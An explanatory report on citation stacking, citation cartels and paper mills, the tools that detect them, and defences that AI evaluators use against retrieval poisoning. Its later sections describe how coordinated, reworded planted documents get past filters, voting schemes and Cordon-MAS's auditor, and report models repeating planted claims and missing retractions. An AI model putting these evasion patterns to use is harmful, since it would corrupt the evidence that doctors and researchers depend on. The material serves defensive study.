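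High thresholds don't prevent every false alarm. In 2018 Clarivate suppressed two journals on the history of economics because a third, *History of Economic Ideas*, had supplied 56% of the citations counted in one journal's impact factor and 64% in the other's. Nearly all of these citations seem to have come from one article, a survey of what the field's journals had published in the previous two years. The editor of *History of Economic Ideas* explained this in a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen's report (2018) and said the two suppressed journals bore no responsibility. Another commenter said the field's annual conferences draw one or two hundred scholars, and in a field that small, one long reference list could easily dominate the citations.

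Clarivate says it measures distortion and doesn't presume a motive. By that standard the decision was defensible, since one survey article had supplied most of the citations behind two impact factors. But universities often treat suppression as a mark against a journal and its authors, whatever Clarivate intends. Critics asked why Clarivate hadn't just left the survey out of the calculation.

Editors of other suppressed journals have also offered innocent explanations. The editor of *Climate Change Economics* told Retraction Watch that so many of its citations came from an environmental science journal because its papers needed links to natural science. The editor also said the journal would not change its policy. The editor of a physics journal that had received 46% of its 2023 citations from one other journal said that nobody could clearly prove or rule out stacking because so many authors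 were involved. Publishers can appeal, but Clarivate considers only appeals based on data.

### What suppression leaves in the index

Suppression removes a journal's impact factor for one year but leaves the journal, its papers and the suspicious citations in Web of Science. Clarivate may then re-evaluate the journal, but even if it delists the journal, the existing papers usually stay.

An AI evaluator may not detect that Clarivate has suppressed a journal, because Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar are separate collections and Clarivate's decisions don't change their citation counts. If a cartel has given a weak trial of the blood-pressure drug fifty extra citations, an evaluator that ranks papers by Semantic Scholar's counts will still rank the trial higher even after Clarivate has suppressed every journal involved.

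Scopus flags journals whose self-citation rate is at least twice that of comparable journals, and its staff and outside advisers then decide whether to keep indexing them. By May 2017 it had discontinued 303 titles, 42 of them for failing such benchmarks. Scopus's head of content strategy told Davis that discontinuing a title ends only the "forward flow" of data, meaning that new citations stop entering the index.

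### Comparing citations with what size and field predict

Clarivate's stacking test compares journals in pairs. If five donors each supply 10% of a recipient's citations, none reaches the 15% threshold, although together they supply half. Kojaku and colleagues designed a program called CIDRE (Citation Donors and Recipients) to find whole groups. It counts only citations to papers from the previous two years, as the impact factor does.

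CIDRE first estimates how often one journal would cite another if nothing but size and field mattered. It works out the fields from the citations themselves, by sorting journals with similar citation patterns into blocks. The estimate is then:

Expected citations from A to B = (A's share of the citations its field gives) × (B's share of the citations its field receives) × (citations from A's field to B's field)

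For example, two small heart journals might belong to a field that gives and receives 50,000 citations a year, with 40,000 staying within the field. Journal A gives 400 citations, or 0.8% of the field's total, and journal B receives 500, or 1%. The expected number of citations from A to B is 0.008 × 0.01 × 40,000 = 3.2. Chance alone would produce seven or more about 4% of the time, but practically never 80.

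CIDRE keeps only the links between journals that are clearly above expectation, after correcting for the huge number of pairs it tests. More than half of A's citations to B, counting papers of any age, must also go to the previous two years. It then gives each journal two scores:

Donor score = excessive citations the journal gives to the group ÷ all citations it gives

Recipient score = excessive citations the journal receives from the group ÷ all citations it receives

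If A cites B 80 times, A's donor score is 80/400, or 20%, and B's recipient score is 80/500, or 16%. CIDRE starts by treating all journals as a single group and removes any whose scores are both below 15%. Each removal can lower the scores of the remaining journals, so CIDRE recalculates them and repeats the step until there are no more journals to remove. The remaining journals form separate clusters, and CIDRE reports the clusters with at least 50 citations between members.

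### CIDRE's record

The researchers ran CIDRE on the citations among 48,821 journals and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019, averaging four journals each. Of the 22 groups that Clarivate or its predecessor had suspended for stacking, CIDRE found 12, including 10 before the suspension. Standard programs for finding clusters in networks matched none of them, because they put a cartel of three or four journals into the much larger cluster formed by its field.

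This comparison slightly favours CIDRE, because the researchers set the 15% threshold after noting that every suspended recipient had received at least that share from its donors. The list of suspensions is also an imperfect standard for judging accuracy, because Clarivate's thresholds are so high.

Some misses were due to the data. CIDRE relied on Microsoft Academic Graph, an index that sometimes lacked retracted papers and their references. In three groups it missed, the donors appeared to give the recipients no citations. CIDRE detected another group once the researchers restored two retracted papers. Retraction can therefore remove evidence of a cartel from an index while the recipients keep the reputation they gained.

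CIDRE can also miss large donors. In 2024 Clarivate suppressed *Resources Policy*, an Elsevier journal, over its citations to two small journals. According to Elsevier, these citations substantially boosted the small journals but made up only 0.6% of those *Resources Policy* gave. Because that donor score is so low, CIDRE would almost certainly discard *Resources Policy* in its first round, and the two recipients might then drop out as well. Clarivate's test avoids this problem because it measures the donor's share of the citations the recipient receives.

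Clarivate had not suspended 159 of the groups that CIDRE found. In 93 of them, more than a fifth of the citations within the group came from one paper or one author. In another 19, more than a fifth went to one paper or one author. In 26 others, the journals shared at least one editor. The remaining 21 had none of these features.

Some of these groups look suspicious. In one, an author on the editorial board of a member journal had written 23 papers that contained 313 citations to the author's own recent work in the group's other journals. In another, 52 papers in a mathematics journal cited recent work in a second journal with the same chief editor, and 107 of their 126 authors had never cited that second journal before.

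Others look harmless. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* published an annual bibliography of 42 pages, 40 of them references, and without it the impact factors of seven literature journals would have fallen by at least 57%. A group of crystallography journals stood out because two of them required authors to cite the paper describing a common piece of software. CIDRE classified this group the same way as the surgery journals whose authors had to cite an editor's guidelines. To tell the two apart, a person has to read the policies and find out who benefits, and Kojaku and colleagues recommend CIDRE only as an aid to expert judgment.

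### One author in many reference lists

Programs that look for groups can miss coerced citations, since the authors who add them needn't cite one another. Wren and Georgescu instead examine how many times each paper cites a given researcher, excluding self-citations. Most papers that cite a researcher do so once or twice, and the number of papers falls steeply and regularly as the number of citations per paper rises. A researcher who often receives many citations from a single paper departs from this curve, and the size of the departure can be tested statistically.

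One measure they use is the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if every citing paper cites the researcher the same number of times, and about 0.63 if ten papers cite the researcher once each and two cite the researcher 20 times each.

An earlier version of Wren and Georgescu's study, *The number of non-self-citations (NSC) to one author...*, lists five warning signs:

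- long unbroken runs of references to the same researcher
- many papers that each cite the researcher several times
- papers that cite the researcher 17 times or more
- multiple citations concentrated in particular journals
- a large share of the researcher's own reference lists devoted to self-citation

None of these signs is conclusive. A researcher who developed a standard method may receive many citations from one paper, and an editor may run a journal on a subject in which a researcher is the leading expert. Several signs together are more convincing, especially the third and fourth, because when extreme cases recur in one journal, an investigator has reason to ask to see its reviews.

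The method needs a long publication record, and the researchers applied it only to prolific authors. Searching for identical reference lists, like those on ResearchGate, works for newer authors, but only if the mill reuses the same list across papers.

### Does the citation make sense?

Another approach is to judge citations one by one. In link prediction, researchers hide some of the citations in a citation graph and have a program guess them from the rest. The program might base its guesses on whether two papers share references, subjects or authors. A citation that it rates as very unlikely, such as a chemistry paper's reference to an article on fake news, is worth checking.

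Link prediction can miss citation cartels. If six heart researchers have cited one another for years, a program trained on the citation graph will treat the next citation between them as normal. It may give a lower rating to an honest researcher's citation of an idea from a distant field. The method is therefore better at detecting isolated purchased citations than long-standing arrangements, unless the program is trained on data that exclude the suspected members.

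Reading the text around a citation avoids this problem. A program can check whether the text mentions the reference at all, and whether the citing sentence is relevant to the cited paper. Bulk citations from mills often fail even the first check. But an author who adds three irrelevant references after a general remark about earlier work would pass it, and experts may disagree about relevance, which the second check has to judge.

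References added only to a paper's Crossref record have no citing sentence in the text to examine. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025) found at least 80,205 such references in the records of 2,782 papers, an average of 29 each. All of them benefited the journal that had published the papers, and one paper gained 6,059 citations. The study tested two automatic ways of finding these references by comparing Crossref's records with other sources. Such comparisons are among the most reliable kinds of detection, because a reference is either in the published paper or not. They can still raise false alarms if a database has failed to read a genuine reference, and they miss fake references that the author has printed in the paper.

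### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate test can give mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a program examines 10,000 groups of authors, of which 100 are citation cartels. If it catches 80% of the cartels and wrongly flags 1% of the other groups, it flags 80 cartels and 99 of the 9,900 honest groups. Only 45% of the flagged groups are cartels.

In general, if p is the share of groups that are cartels, s the share of cartels that the test catches, and f the share of honest groups that it wrongly flags:

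Share of flagged groups that are cartels = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With the same test, the result depends heavily on p:

| Cartels among all groups | Cartels among flagged groups |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 81% |

Nobody knows the value of p. It is presumably higher among groups that someone has complained about than among all groups in an index, so the same test is more trustworthy when an investigator uses it to follow up a complaint than when an index owner runs it on every group.

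A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cartels, which is roughly the choice Clarivate has made. Another option is to add a second test. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would confirm 64 of the 80 cartels and only about one of the 99 honest groups, so 98% of the groups flagged twice would be cartels. In practice the errors are often related. The annual bibliography in the *Keats-Shelley Journal*, for example, would look suspicious on almost any test that uses citations. A second test therefore helps more if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as readership, since suspected mill papers combine high citation counts with few readers.

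### A classifier for paper mill papers

The same arithmetic applies to text classifiers, including the one used in Barnett's study of citations in cancer journals. That classifier comes from *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*BMJ*, January 2026).

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the titles and abstracts of retracted mill papers and presumed genuine ones. They had 2,202 of each, and set some aside for adjusting and testing the model. The model scores each sentence separately and averages the scores. The team also tested it on 3,094 suspected mill papers that experts in image manipulation had collected, along with 3,100 controls. The model's accuracy was 91%. It then flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87%.

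An accuracy of 91% means that 9% of the program's decisions in the test were wrong, but that includes both missed mill papers and false alarms. The test had almost equal numbers of mill papers and controls, so the share of mill papers that it caught and the share of controls that it passed must average 91%. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the controls, for instance, it caught 85% of the mill papers. Combined with the 9.87% flagged in the whole literature, each possible split implies a different result:

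| Genuine papers wrongly flagged | Mill papers caught | Mill papers in the literature | Mill papers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 10.8% | 91% |
| 3% | 85% | 8.4% | 72% |
| 5% | 87% | 5.9% | 52% |
| 9% | 91% | 1.1% | 10% |

The team chose a cut-off to keep false alarms low, so the first two rows are more plausible than the last. But those rows are reliable only if the program does as well on ordinary papers as it did in the test, and the controls weren't ordinary. They came from leading journals such as *Cell*, from Nordic institutions and, in the training data, from highly cited Taiwanese papers. An honest but routine paper from a less prominent laboratory probably looks more like a mill paper than these do. The true false-alarm rate could therefore be higher than in the test, and the number of mill papers lower.

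Any false alarms would disproportionately affect Chinese institutions, where the program flagged more than 170,000 papers, 36% of China's cancer articles. The team anticipated that the program might flag papers because of the way Chinese authors write English, so it included 101 papers from China and 600 from Taiwan among the controls. That reduces the risk, but the controls from China all came from four elite journals. The team describes a flag as a statistical screen, not an accusation.

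These errors matter a great deal when deciding whether to trust one trial, but less when tracking trends, as long as they stay fairly constant. The program also wasn't designed for a report on the blood-pressure drug. It covered only research articles and excluded papers classified as clinical trials, which the team thought would need a separate program.

### Who finds manipulation, and how soon

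Clarivate's predecessor learned of the first stacking case it acted on from a tip-off. According to a detailed comment under Davis's 2017 article, a publisher noticed a suspicious rise in another journal's impact factor, traced it to one article in the index and alerted the company. At first, the company judged journals on the previous year's published data, so one inflated impact factor always appeared before the journal was suppressed. It later made the check earlier to prevent this. Even now, a citation made in January 2025 does not affect a suppression decision until June 2026.

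Algorithms can detect coordinated citation years before an investigation does, but somebody has to act on what they find. CIDRE flagged two of the surgery journals in citation data for 2018 and three in data for 2019. In a paper posted in 2020, Kojaku and colleagues described the rule requiring authors to cite the guidelines. Retraction Watch's investigation appeared about six years later, and the publisher dropped the rule only after that.

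Individual investigators can also raise concerns early. In June 2024 Alexander Magazinov, who looks for problems in published papers, wrote to *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* to ask how one person had received at least 809 citations from six of its articles. That is about 135 per article, and Wren and Georgescu found that even 17 is extremely rare. A year later, Clarivate suppressed the journal's impact factor for stacking, but the suppression concerned citations to another journal, *Chemical Methodologies*, so it doesn't confirm his suspicion about the six articles. The publisher, Wiley, told Retraction Watch that an internal investigation had found no integrity issues and that it had appealed. Magazinov posted his email in the comments below Retraction Watch's article.

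People like Magazinov find cases that a program would miss or rank too low, and they can explain what is wrong with a particular paper. But they choose what to look at, often because they have already noticed something odd, so their finds are weak evidence of how common manipulation is. Algorithms can apply the same rule to everything in an index, but somebody has to check the lists they produce. Kojaku and colleagues inspected their groups by hand and warn that this would be hard for networks of authors, which are far larger.

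Correcting the literature takes even longer. Clarivate put the journal *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025 amid concerns about paper mills. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted another 119 papers in October 2026. An AI evaluator could have retrieved those papers without a retraction notice for more than two years after Clarivate first had doubts about the journal.

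### How manipulators adapt

Punishment seems to change the behaviour of journals that get caught. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that self-citation falls sharply after a journal regains its impact factor. CIDRE detected seven of the suspended groups for several years before their suspension, but none of the suspended groups a year afterwards. Some may have stopped, and others may have learned to stay below the threshold.

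Davis argued that Clarivate should publish its thresholds because its tests had already become a numbers game. Secrecy makes it harder for journals to aim just below a limit, but a list of suppressed journals with their percentages reveals roughly where the limit is. The commenter who described the first tip-off replied that any threshold leaves one journal just above it and another just below. Ludo Waltman, a citation data specialist at Leiden University, preferred publishing metrics for all journals, along with statistics that would help readers spot gaming. But the commenter noted that the Journal Citation Reports had shown each journal's self-citations since the 1970s, and few people had looked at them.

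Other manipulators change their method. A journal that fears a test for citation stacking can spread its citations among more partners, which group detection is meant to catch. A publisher can hide references in Crossref records, where reviewers and readers won't see them. When Scopus dropped journals that a broker was using, the broker found new ones.

Text classifiers go out of date faster, because they learn from papers that somebody has already caught. The *BMJ* study's program relies on templates that mills used in the past, but a mill that has a language model write each paper from scratch doesn't need them. The team expects AI to make detection harder. Citation patterns may stay useful for longer, since a mill can easily vary a paper's wording but can't leave out the citations its customers have paid for.

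## Checks inside the AI evaluator

Publishers and index owners can take years to correct a manipulated literature, so an AI evaluator needs its own checks. It can filter out suspicious passages, judge each passage separately and take a vote, limit what untrusted text can influence, or trace a wrong answer back to its source. Most of these checks work much better against a single planted document than against a coordinated set, because the documents in a set appear to confirm one another. Attacks published in 2026 got through existing filters, voting schemes and other defences.

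### Filtering suspicious passages

The simplest filters remove nearly identical passages before the model answers. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested filters on sets of six passages that all supported the same false answer. Filters that compare wording caught every set of plain copies but could miss sets that reworded the claim. Comparing embeddings catches more rewording, but catching the last 14.2% of these sets made false alarms nine times as common among honest passages on the same topic. Reports on trials of one drug are all on the same topic, so a filter that strict could easily remove genuine ones.

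Varying the wording of the planted passages also made them more effective. In a test where the passages always reached the model, plain copies produced the false answer 4.0% of the time and reworded ones 22.8%. The experiments in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest a reason, since most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than the effect of a single message would predict. Models therefore seem somewhat resistant to copying, but only when it is obvious.

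A stricter filter, TrustRAG, removes groups of passages whose embeddings are unusually close together, along with passages that conflict with what the model learned in training. Jung and colleagues ran it on NeoQA, whose questions are about fictional content, so a model can answer them only from the documents provided. Even without an attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. A model's training data also contains little about a new drug, so this kind of filter might delete the only genuine trials.

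### Judging passages separately and voting

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It splits the retrieved passages into small groups. The model answers from each group separately, and RobustRAG combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore affect only its own group's answer.

Suppose an AI judge retrieves ten passages on the blood-pressure drug and reaches a verdict on each one separately. Eight support answer A, that the drug has little effect, which is correct. One supports answer B, that it works well, and one doesn't settle the question. A leads by seven votes. A manipulator who replaces an A passage with a planted B passage takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the lead shrinks by two. Replacing any other passage shrinks it by one at most. After r replacements:

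A's lead ≥ 7 − 2r

With three replacements, A still leads by at least one vote, whatever the planted passages say. Four can reverse the result:

| Passages | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 8 | 1 | A |
| Three A passages replaced | 5 | 4 | A |
| Four replaced | 4 | 5 | B |
| Five replaced | 3 | 6 | B |
| Five replaced, but the judge counts them as one source | 3 | 2 | A |

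In the last row, the judge recognises that the five planted passages have the same origin and counts them as one vote. With its original vote, B has two, so A wins three to two. But the judge has to apply the same rule to both sides. If A's three remaining passages all describe a single trial, they also count as one vote, and B wins two to one.

RobustRAG's guarantee follows the same principle, but its answers are free text, so it counts keywords or combines the model's probabilities for each next word. On one set of questions without an attack, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever a small number of planted passages said. They mostly tested one planted passage in ten. The ordinary system had no such proof for any question. Against two known kinds of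 attack, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

Xiang and colleagues point out that no method that relies only on the passages can succeed unless the useful honest ones outnumber the planted ones. Medical questions may not meet that condition. The Cochrane reviews discussed earlier relied on about two trials per question, and if a planted report displaces one of two genuine ones, the vote is tied.

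*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of retrieved passages instead of single passages. The method looks for the smallest region of embedding space that contains more than half of the combinations, and uses the passages at its centre. This requires most combinations to be free of planted text. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. Two planted passages leave 28 pairs clean, but three leave only 21, which is less than half. When 20% of the retrieved passages were planted, the method reached 71% accuracy on one question set, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. The paper proves a limit on how far planted passages can move the combined embedding, but it doesn't prove that the resulting answer is correct.

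A third method looks for contradictions. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a model answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for conflict. The program keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. The paper's proof covers cases in which at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the second model makes few mistakes.

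ReliabilityRAG also has a version for long lists of documents, which draws samples and gives more reliable documents a better chance of selection. Shen and colleagues name citation counts as one possible measure of reliability. If an evaluator used citation counts, someone could manipulate the defence itself by buying fifty citations for a weak trial, which would then appear in more samples.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

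Detecting a false claim doesn't always stop a model from repeating it. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to check its documents for contradictions and ignore suspicious information. The share of answers that endorsed the planted claim fell only from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes endorsed a claim after noting the contradiction in its reasoning.

Their system, Cordon-MAS, therefore keeps the original documents away from the component that writes the answer. An extractor reads the documents and turns them into short factual claims, which removes persuasive wording. An auditor compares claims from different documents and rejects the risky ones. A gate then decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and a synthesizer writes the answer from those claims alone. The auditor calculates risk as follows:

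Risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence is how much the answer changes if the claim is left out. Support is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with a risk above 0.65. With made-up values for three trials of the blood-pressure drug, the rule works like this:

| Claim | Influence | Support | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
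| False trial, planted alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Rejected |
| False trial in a coordinated set | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | Accepted |
| Genuine trial with a surprising result | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Rejected |

Coordination lowers a planted claim's risk score because the other planted documents support the claim and reduce its influence on the answer. Leaving out one claim changes the answer less when similar claims remain.

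The team tested the system on 50 questions from each of five sets. Without a defence, 27.5% of answers endorsed the planted claim. TrustRAG reduced this to 26.0%, RobustRAG to 14.3% and Cordon-MAS to 2.1%. The last figure may be too low, since the rate on the set of scientific claims was 2.0% in one sample of questions and 26.5% in another.

Planted documents did much better when several of them confirmed one another, getting past the auditor 70.3% of the time and through the whole system 63.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that once an attacker controls several sources, agreement within the corpus is no longer independent evidence, and the system needs outside information such as provenance. The defence against *FORGE* described earlier, which leaves planted documents in place, has a similar limit.

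### Counting independent sources

AI systems miscount sources even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers that had passed an automatic check for correctness, all from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. In 85 of them (33%), the assistant cited several web pages as support, but the pages traced back to too few independent sources.

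The team then trained a small language model to grade how answers use their sources, based on whether the sources are independent, among other things. On 1,160 test cases, the model gave exactly the right grade 83.9% of the time, compared with 38.3% before training. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to spot ordinary repetition on the web, though repetition is harder to spot when a manipulator hides the connection between documents.

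Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved that text alone can't, in general, show whether reports are independent. Suppose two reports both say that a drug works, each is right 70% of the time, and the judge starts with even odds. If the reports are independent, the chance that the drug works is 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. If one is a copy of the other, the chance is 70%. The text may be the same in both cases, so a judge that has only the text must give the same estimate for both. In at least one case, that estimate will be wrong by seven percentage points or more.

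Bara also tested this with more than 20,000 calls to language models, which read invented documents and reported what they found. One method of combining the reports treated them all as independent. As the number of reports from a single document rose from 1 to 32, the share of the method's estimated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. Grouping reports that looked alike did not reliably fix this. The number of groups changed by 1.4 on average when only the presentation changed, but by 0.04 when the number of real sources changed fourfold.

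An evaluator therefore needs clues from outside the text. Shared authors are the easiest to check, though a manipulator can invent names. An evaluator can also compare reference lists by dividing the number of references two papers share by the number of distinct references across both lists. Two honest trial reports that each cite 40 references and share 10 of them would have an overlap of 10/70, or 14%. The matching lists that researchers found on ResearchGate had an overlap of 100%.

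Upload history can reveal connections that authors have hidden. Five reports that one account posted in the same week probably deserve less weight than five independent reports. Registration dates are harder to fake than publication dates, as the suspicious Zenodo records showed. A shared dataset is another sign that two papers aren't independent. Programs such as CIDRE could also help by finding unusual groups in the citation graph.

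Each clue can also mislead. The eight teams who study a rare heart condition share co-authors and references because their field is small, and an evaluator that counted them as one source would discard real agreement. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) argues more generally that discounting reports only because they share a source label loses information. Two reports from one source can each add information unless their errors are identical.

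A partial discount avoids the choice between one vote and five. If m related sources have an average correlation of ρ, their combined weight is:

Effective number of sources = m ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Five sources count as five if they are unrelated (ρ = 0), as 1.67 if ρ = 0.5, and as one if they are perfect copies (ρ = 1). In the vote on the blood-pressure drug, ρ = 0.5 would give B 2.67 votes against A's three. A would lose if the judge set ρ below 0.375, so the result depends on ρ, which is hard to estimate. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes this discount for sources that share an author or come from the same original document, but does not test its rule for grouping them.

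Manipulators can also forge provenance. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a claimed origin changed how much weight models gave to evidence, even when nothing confirmed the claim. Bara adds that giving independent sources more weight rewards people for hiding connections. Records kept by a third party, such as a DOI agency's registration dates, are therefore more useful than provenance details in the document itself.

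In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting program that groups its evidence by source. A language model reads each piece of evidence alone, estimates what it implies, and names its source. The program then keeps one item from each source and combines the estimates by a fixed formula. Without the grouping step, the program's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.088 to 0.158. Nobody was trying to deceive the program in these tests. The model also has to name the source after reading only one item, so it can't notice that two documents have the same reference list.

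Nobody appears to have tested any of these systems on citation manipulation. The attacks in these studies used planted false text, not bought citations or citation cartels, so it is unknown whether a check for independent sources would detect either.

### Checking for retractions

Retraction checks are simpler because the information is public. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. For 79% of the retracted papers the study checked, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. But OpenAlex flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in a separate sample. An evaluator that looked up each paper in an index like OpenAlex would catch nearly all known retractions.

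Models can't reliably identify retracted papers from memory. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models about 161 high-profile retracted articles, and they identified only 12 to 18% as retracted. Often they had apparently only checked the title and abstract for a notice. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the retractions or other problems.

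*Dead Science Walking* also proposes a score for AI systems that write research reports:

Score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

A report scores 0.8 if two of its ten supporting citations are to retracted papers and carry no warning. A false paper can lower the score only after it has been retracted, so a report that relies entirely on recent paper mill articles could score a perfect 1.

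An evaluator could get an earlier warning by checking whether Clarivate has suppressed a journal's impact factor or put the journal on hold, or whether Scopus has stopped indexing it. No one seems to have tested this in a published system. A bad result should lower the evaluator's confidence in a paper without excluding it, because a journal that is on hold or has lost its impact factor can still publish sound trials.

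### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the first study of tracing wrong answers to the texts that caused them, describes a system in which users report a wrong answer with a feedback button. The service sends the question and answer to a program that searches the database for the texts responsible. The operator can then remove them so that other users don't get the same false answer.

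Newer methods trace errors more precisely. RAGCharacter, from *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), first finds the responsible passage and then the exact characters within it. If someone had added one false sentence to a long discussion page, the operator could hide that sentence and keep the rest. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also describes methods that need less computation and use the model's attention, a record of which words influenced its output.

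A simple way to trace an answer is to remove one source at a time and see what changes. LEAP can do this without calling the language model again, because its final step is a fixed calculation. But this test can miss a coordinated set. In the earlier vote, five planted passages gave B a lead of six to three. If the judge removes one of them, B still wins five to three, so no single passage appears responsible. To see their combined effect, the judge would have to remove all five together, which again requires knowing that they are connected.

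Somebody also has to notice the error. A user who asks about a famous mountain will probably recognise a wrong answer, but a doctor who asks about a new drug may not. If honest researchers have analysed false data, someone then has to trace the error past their paper to the dataset, where a provenance audit might find the problem.

### What the checks cost

Voting and consistency checks disadvantage honest minority findings. If a drug appears safe in the first nine reports and a careful tenth trial finds kidney damage, the vote will go against the tenth, and ReliabilityRAG may remove it before the model writes its answer. An evaluator can reduce this harm by reporting the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues' grading scheme rewards answers that identify which sources disagree and weigh them by authority, date and internal consistency. Of the 256 Yuanbao answers, 32 overlooked a conflict among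 their sources.

Checks that favour established sources penalise new authors. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reranked 120 health documents using a reliability score for each type of source. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but the average for retrieving adversarial documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. Such reranking could therefore push down a sound trial from an unknown laboratory while still retrieving most planted documents. Citation counts would be a worse measure, because new authors have few citations and dishonest authors can buy them.

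Some defences also refuse to answer many questions. Without an attack, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions, getting about 49% of the total right and 11% wrong. An undefended system answered every question and got about 53% right and 47% wrong. Many doctors would accept that trade-off, but someone who needs a quick overview of a field might not.

The extra steps take time and money. Cordon-MAS took 2.2 times as long as the undefended system and cost 2.8 times as much. LEAP used about twice as many tokens as a single forecast from the same evidence, and its typical response time rose from 6.2 to 10.4 seconds. For 20 documents, ReliabilityRAG generates 20 separate answers and compares up to 190 pairs of them before it writes the final one.

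An evaluator can save some of this effort by searching only when it is unsure. Badshah and colleagues built a judge that first answers from memory, searches the web if its uncertainty is too high, and abstains if it is still unsure. At a permitted error rate of 20%, one judge accepted about 45% of its verdicts on general-knowledge questions without searching. The researchers set the uncertainty limits using questions with known answers, so the guarantee on the error rate assumes that later questions resemble those. A manipulator can break that assumption, because a convincing false trial may make the judge confident in a wrong verdict.
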